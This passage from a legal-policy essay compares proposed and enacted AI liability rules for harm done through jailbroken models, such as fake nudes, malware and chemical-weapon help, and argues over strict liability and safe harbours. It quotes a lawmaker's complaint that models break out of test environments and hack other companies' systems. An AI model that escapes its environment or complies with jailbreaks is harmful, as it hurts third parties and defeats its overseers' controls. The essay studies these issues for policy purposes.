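Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

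Whether that covers a jailbroken output depends on whose intention counts. The developer never intended its generator to make fake nudes and had trained it to refuse, but the user did intend it, and the model did what he asked. Jacobs's explanation suggests that the sponsors had in mind models that act without anyone's encouragement. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, she complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." On that view, a jailbreak is the user's intended act and falls outside the rule.

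The word "action" is another obstacle. An image generator gives a picture to the person who requested it, and that person acts against the woman. Grok's public replies would fit the word better, since Grok itself posted the pictures. So would a break-in to a company's network by a jailbroken AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, at a user's request. The sponsors are still inviting comments, and they could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence on whether "unintended" includes what a user obtains by defeating a safeguard.

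The draft's other provisions may matter more for jailbreaks than its liability rules. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a dangerous one. Those standards could require models to resist publicly available jailbreak prompts. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

Two other drafts might help the woman with a different problem, showing that the developer owed her a duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls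 out AI liability proposal*. The CLAIM Act covers harm by AI agents, so it may not apply to an ordinary image generator. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework the same day, but it addresses catastrophic risks.

### Punishing companies for crimes involving chatbots

Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 he proposed fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Payments to victims would improve on the European ban on nudifiers, under which fines go to the public budget.

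"Participate" is hard to apply to a jailbroken chatbot, because people participate in a crime when they know roughly what is going on. If software can participate at all, a chatbot seems to do so when it answers an open request to undress a named woman, but it seems more like something tricked when it helps write malware for a man who has concealed his purpose. Shared prompts include both open and deceptive requests, so a law like this would need to state whether deceiving the system excuses the company.

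At a September 30 hearing, senators of both parties went further and called for both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. This would often change little for users, because making malware or defrauding someone is already a crime.

Criminal liability for developers is a much bigger step. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay published in July 2026, supports it and proposes treating a model's acts, and its intent if it has any, as those of the company that runs it. One reader replied that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that the law shouldn't treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. The essay's author answered that a model is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies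 usually face fines, not prison. The reader has the better argument on jailbreaks, because a company that ignored a report may deserve a penalty for ignoring it but did not decide to make an intimate image of anyone.

### The same catastrophe under two bills

Two state-level texts define a catastrophe similarly but would treat the AI's developer in opposite ways if a terrorist copied a jailbreak prompt from a forum, used it to get help with a chemical weapon and killed 150 people.

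The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for states to adopt. The bill covers events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage and makes developers of the most powerful models liable "without regard to fault." It contains no misuse defence, so a developer could only dispute that its model caused the harm. Users are not liable under the bill, but their liability under other laws is unchanged. The bill also voids contract terms that make others reimburse the developer, so a clause like the one xAI is using against Harwood would have no effect in such a case.

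In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill in February 2026 to limit developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the AI commits without meaningful human involvement. WIRED reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

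A developer could lose this protection if someone had already reported the prompt to it. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and a company that receives a working bypass of its chemical weapons safeguards and does nothing comes close to that. But the bill only requires the developer to have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that tested carefully before launch and was merely slow and disorganised afterwards would keep its immunity.

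The threshold also has a perverse effect, because a careless developer could have to compensate 99 seriously injured people under ordinary law but owe nothing if there were 100. The immunity also doesn't apply when a user directs a jailbroken agent through a billion-dollar cyberattack, since a human was involved throughout, and it is hard to see why a developer should be better protected from liability when its system commits the crime alone.

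Neither text would affect the woman in the images, because her loss is far below both thresholds. A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify the most powerful AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. A prompt probably isn't such an alteration.

### The RISE Act and the White House framework

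Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for developers with a duty to disclose how they train and specify their models. Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, so it would not protect the developer in the running example.

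It could apply if a doctor pasted in a shared prompt to get dosage advice that a chatbot had refused to give, and the advice injured a patient. The patient would have to sue the doctor instead of the developer. That seems tolerable, because the doctor has a duty to check the advice and usually has insurance. The developer would also have to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant way its system fails. That condition suits jailbreaks better than the one in Illinois, because it continues to apply after release.

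In March 2026, the White House took a broader position, recommending in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The framework does not itself change any law. The professional association IAPP notes that President Trump has since changed direction on oversight of the most powerful models, but that is a separate issue from who is liable for users' crimes.

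A court could decide that the framework's ban on penalties doesn't apply to negligence damages, which mainly compensate the jailbreak victim. The ban also protects developers only if the user broke the law. A developer could therefore invoke it in a state where making a fake nude is a crime, but might have no protection in a state where only publishing one is a crime and the user kept the images to himself. Developers would then, perversely, be safer in states that take the harm more seriously.

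### California's law on autonomous AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This probably won't affect a misuse defence, in which a developer blames a person for jailbreaking the system. That defence relies on evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which the statute expressly allows defendants to present.

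It could still matter in a case where the developer can't explain why its model followed one prompt after refusing many similar ones. Arguing that the model did something unexpected resembles arguing that it acted autonomously. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill is stricter because it also rules out the defence that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design," which is how a developer would describe a model that had followed a jailbreak prompt.

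| Proposal | What happens after a shared prompt works | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer pays if the product was defective and the misuse foreseeable; the user is liable too | Introduced in September 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | Depends on whether "unintended" refers to the developer or the user | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| Florida proposal | The company pays if its chatbot "participated" in a crime | Proposed in September 2026 |
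| Model catastrophe bill | The developer pays for a catastrophe, regardless of fault | Available for states to adopt |
| Illinois bill | The developer does not pay for a catastrophe unless it was at least reckless | Introduced in February 2026 |
| RISE Act | A professional who used the prompt for a client pays; otherwise no change | Introduced in June 2025 |
| White House framework | States could not penalise the developer for the user's unlawful conduct | Recommendation to Congress, March 2026 |
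| California's autonomy law | Probably no change | In force since January 2026 |

### Should developers pay without fault?

Law professor Gabriel Weil is the best-known advocate of strict liability for the makers of advanced AI. He argues that training and releasing such systems is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, and that the companies that choose to do it should bear the risks they create. Under negligence law, by contrast, victims go uncompensated for harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent.

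In the earlier example, the expected harm from a known prompt was $2 million. If the $200,000 fix would prevent half the images, a sensible developer would make it under either negligence or strict liability. The women would bear the remaining $1 million of harm under negligence, whereas the developer would pay for it under strict liability. Strict liability doesn't make an ineffective fix worth buying, but a developer without a better one would be liable for the full $2 million, which gives it a reason to find one or withdraw the feature.

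Strict liability may also lead to more testing. A contributor to the discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argued that negligence rules can discourage companies from studying their own risks, because the results may later prove that they knew about them. A strictly liable company pays whether or not it knew, so it has good reason to test prompts posted on Reddit before its users try them.

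The usual objection to strict liability is that it would stifle innovation. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But that could still shut down products that do more good than harm, because developers collect only part of the benefit. Suppose an image generator is worth $100 million a year to the public, of which $30 million reaches the developer as profit, and its misuse causes $40 million of harm. Society is $60 million better off with the generator, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million and shut it down. Supporters of Weil's position can answer that the developer would first try better safeguards, and that cutting the harm to $25 million would make the generator profitable again. This is a good answer if such safeguards exist, and for fake nudes they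 seem to, at least in part, since software can examine the finished picture.

No company could pay the full damages for a catastrophe. If a developer worth $50 billion creates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $500 million. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, such as a jailbreak that led to three poisonings but could easily have led to thousands. American courts may not go that far. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a case with $10 million in compensation would usually bring less than $100 million in punitive damages.

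Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would make developers pay for the risk in advance through premiums. An insurer might charge less to a company that quickly fixes reported prompts. But insurers have little experience of such losses, and some may refuse to cover them. Compulsory insurance would then effectively ban smaller developers. The American nuclear industry avoids this problem with a shared pool. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, all owners contribute if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, and the law caps their total liability. Such a pool could work for the largest AI companies, though victims would again bear any losses above the cap.

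### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Another theory, associated with Guido Calabresi, would place liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* raises the same question for AI, whether some parties should bear more responsibility because they are better able to identify and reduce risks.

The user could most easily have prevented the harm, by leaving his former colleague alone, but a possible judgment won't deter a man who thinks nobody will find him or who has nothing to lose. Among the others, the cheapest avoider changes over time. In March the prompt author could have sent a private report with almost no effort. From April the developer could protect every possible victim with one repair, while thousands of women could do nothing to protect themselves. The theory therefore gives a strong reason to hold the developer liable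 after notice, and a weaker one before.

Its main weakness is that courts would have to work out the cheapest precaution in every case. A legislature could avoid much of that work by setting a simple default. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever runs a model liable for what it does. OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT, but a person who ran a downloaded model on his own computer would be liable for that model.

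In the discussion that followed, one reader warned that this would encourage companies to release models for download, because they would no longer be liable for them. The author replied that businesses would rather pay a company such as Anthropic to run a model and carry the risk. That may be right about businesses, but a man who wants fake nudes will run the model himself, and he has no money to pay a judgment. The model catastrophe bill closes this gap for the worst harms by making whoever releases a downloadable model liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Such a rule would probably stop some companies from releasing their models at all.

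Readers also disagreed about liability when someone tricks a model. One thought that no model could be immune to manipulation, so penalizing every manipulated act would amount to a ban. Another suggested being more lenient with the company if a person had made a great effort to trick the model. But only the author of a shared prompt has to make that effort, so leniency should decrease as the prompt spreads.

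### A safe harbour for careful developers

A safe harbour protects a company that meets a stated standard, as the Illinois and RISE bills would. At its best, it gives developers a clear target and lets insurers know what they are insuring. It also rewards companies for writing down what they know, while ordinary litigation may tempt them to write down as little as possible. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' liability and improves safety.

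LawAI makes the main objection, although its commentary criticizes a regulatory scheme. It argues that developers should ask what would make their systems safe, and not just "what boxes they have to check." This applies especially to jailbreaks, because a protocol written in January can't mention a prompt posted in March, and a company could follow the protocol faithfully while the prompt spreads.

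A standard can address that by covering what a company does after release. It could require the developer to test popular public prompts every week, have a person read reports of working ones, and act on serious reports within, say, 14 days. A developer that did so would be protected from claims over prompts it hadn't yet fixed, though the company in the running example wouldn't qualify. Victims harmed during the 14 days would get nothing from the developer. The period should be shorter for prompts that produce fake nudes of real people than for prompts that produce insults.

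Negligence law could develop into something similar without a new statute. Ryan Calo told Axios that it can still push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But that takes years of decided cases, and cases that settle set no precedent.

### Liability for the wrongdoer alone

One argument for suing only the user is fairness, since he chose the victim, typed the request and defeated a measure meant to stop him. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 2005, when it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The case for protecting AI developers is in some ways stronger, because a general-purpose model has far more harmless uses than a gun. A company that must pay for its users' crimes will also refuse more innocent requests and watch its customers more closely. The argument is stronger still for downloadable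 models, because a developer can't watch or stop what strangers do with them, and the threat of unlimited claims could leave students and small businesses without free models.

But many users can't pay, and some are impossible to find. If the man who made the images has $20,000 and the woman's loss is $5 million, she could recover less than half a percent of it by suing him. His insurance won't help either, because liability policies generally exclude deliberate harm and California forbids insurers to cover it. Insurers can, however, cover the developer's carelessness.

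Supporters could answer that the public should compensate her, as states already do for some victims of violent crime. That would protect her without burdening developers, but those schemes mostly pay for medical bills and lost wages up to modest limits, and taxpayers would be covering a loss that a $200,000 repair might have prevented. The 2005 gun law is also an imperfect precedent for complete immunity, because it still allows some claims against a seller who supplies a gun to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. A developer is in a comparable position if it keeps running a generator after learning that a popular prompt lets users make fake nudes with it.
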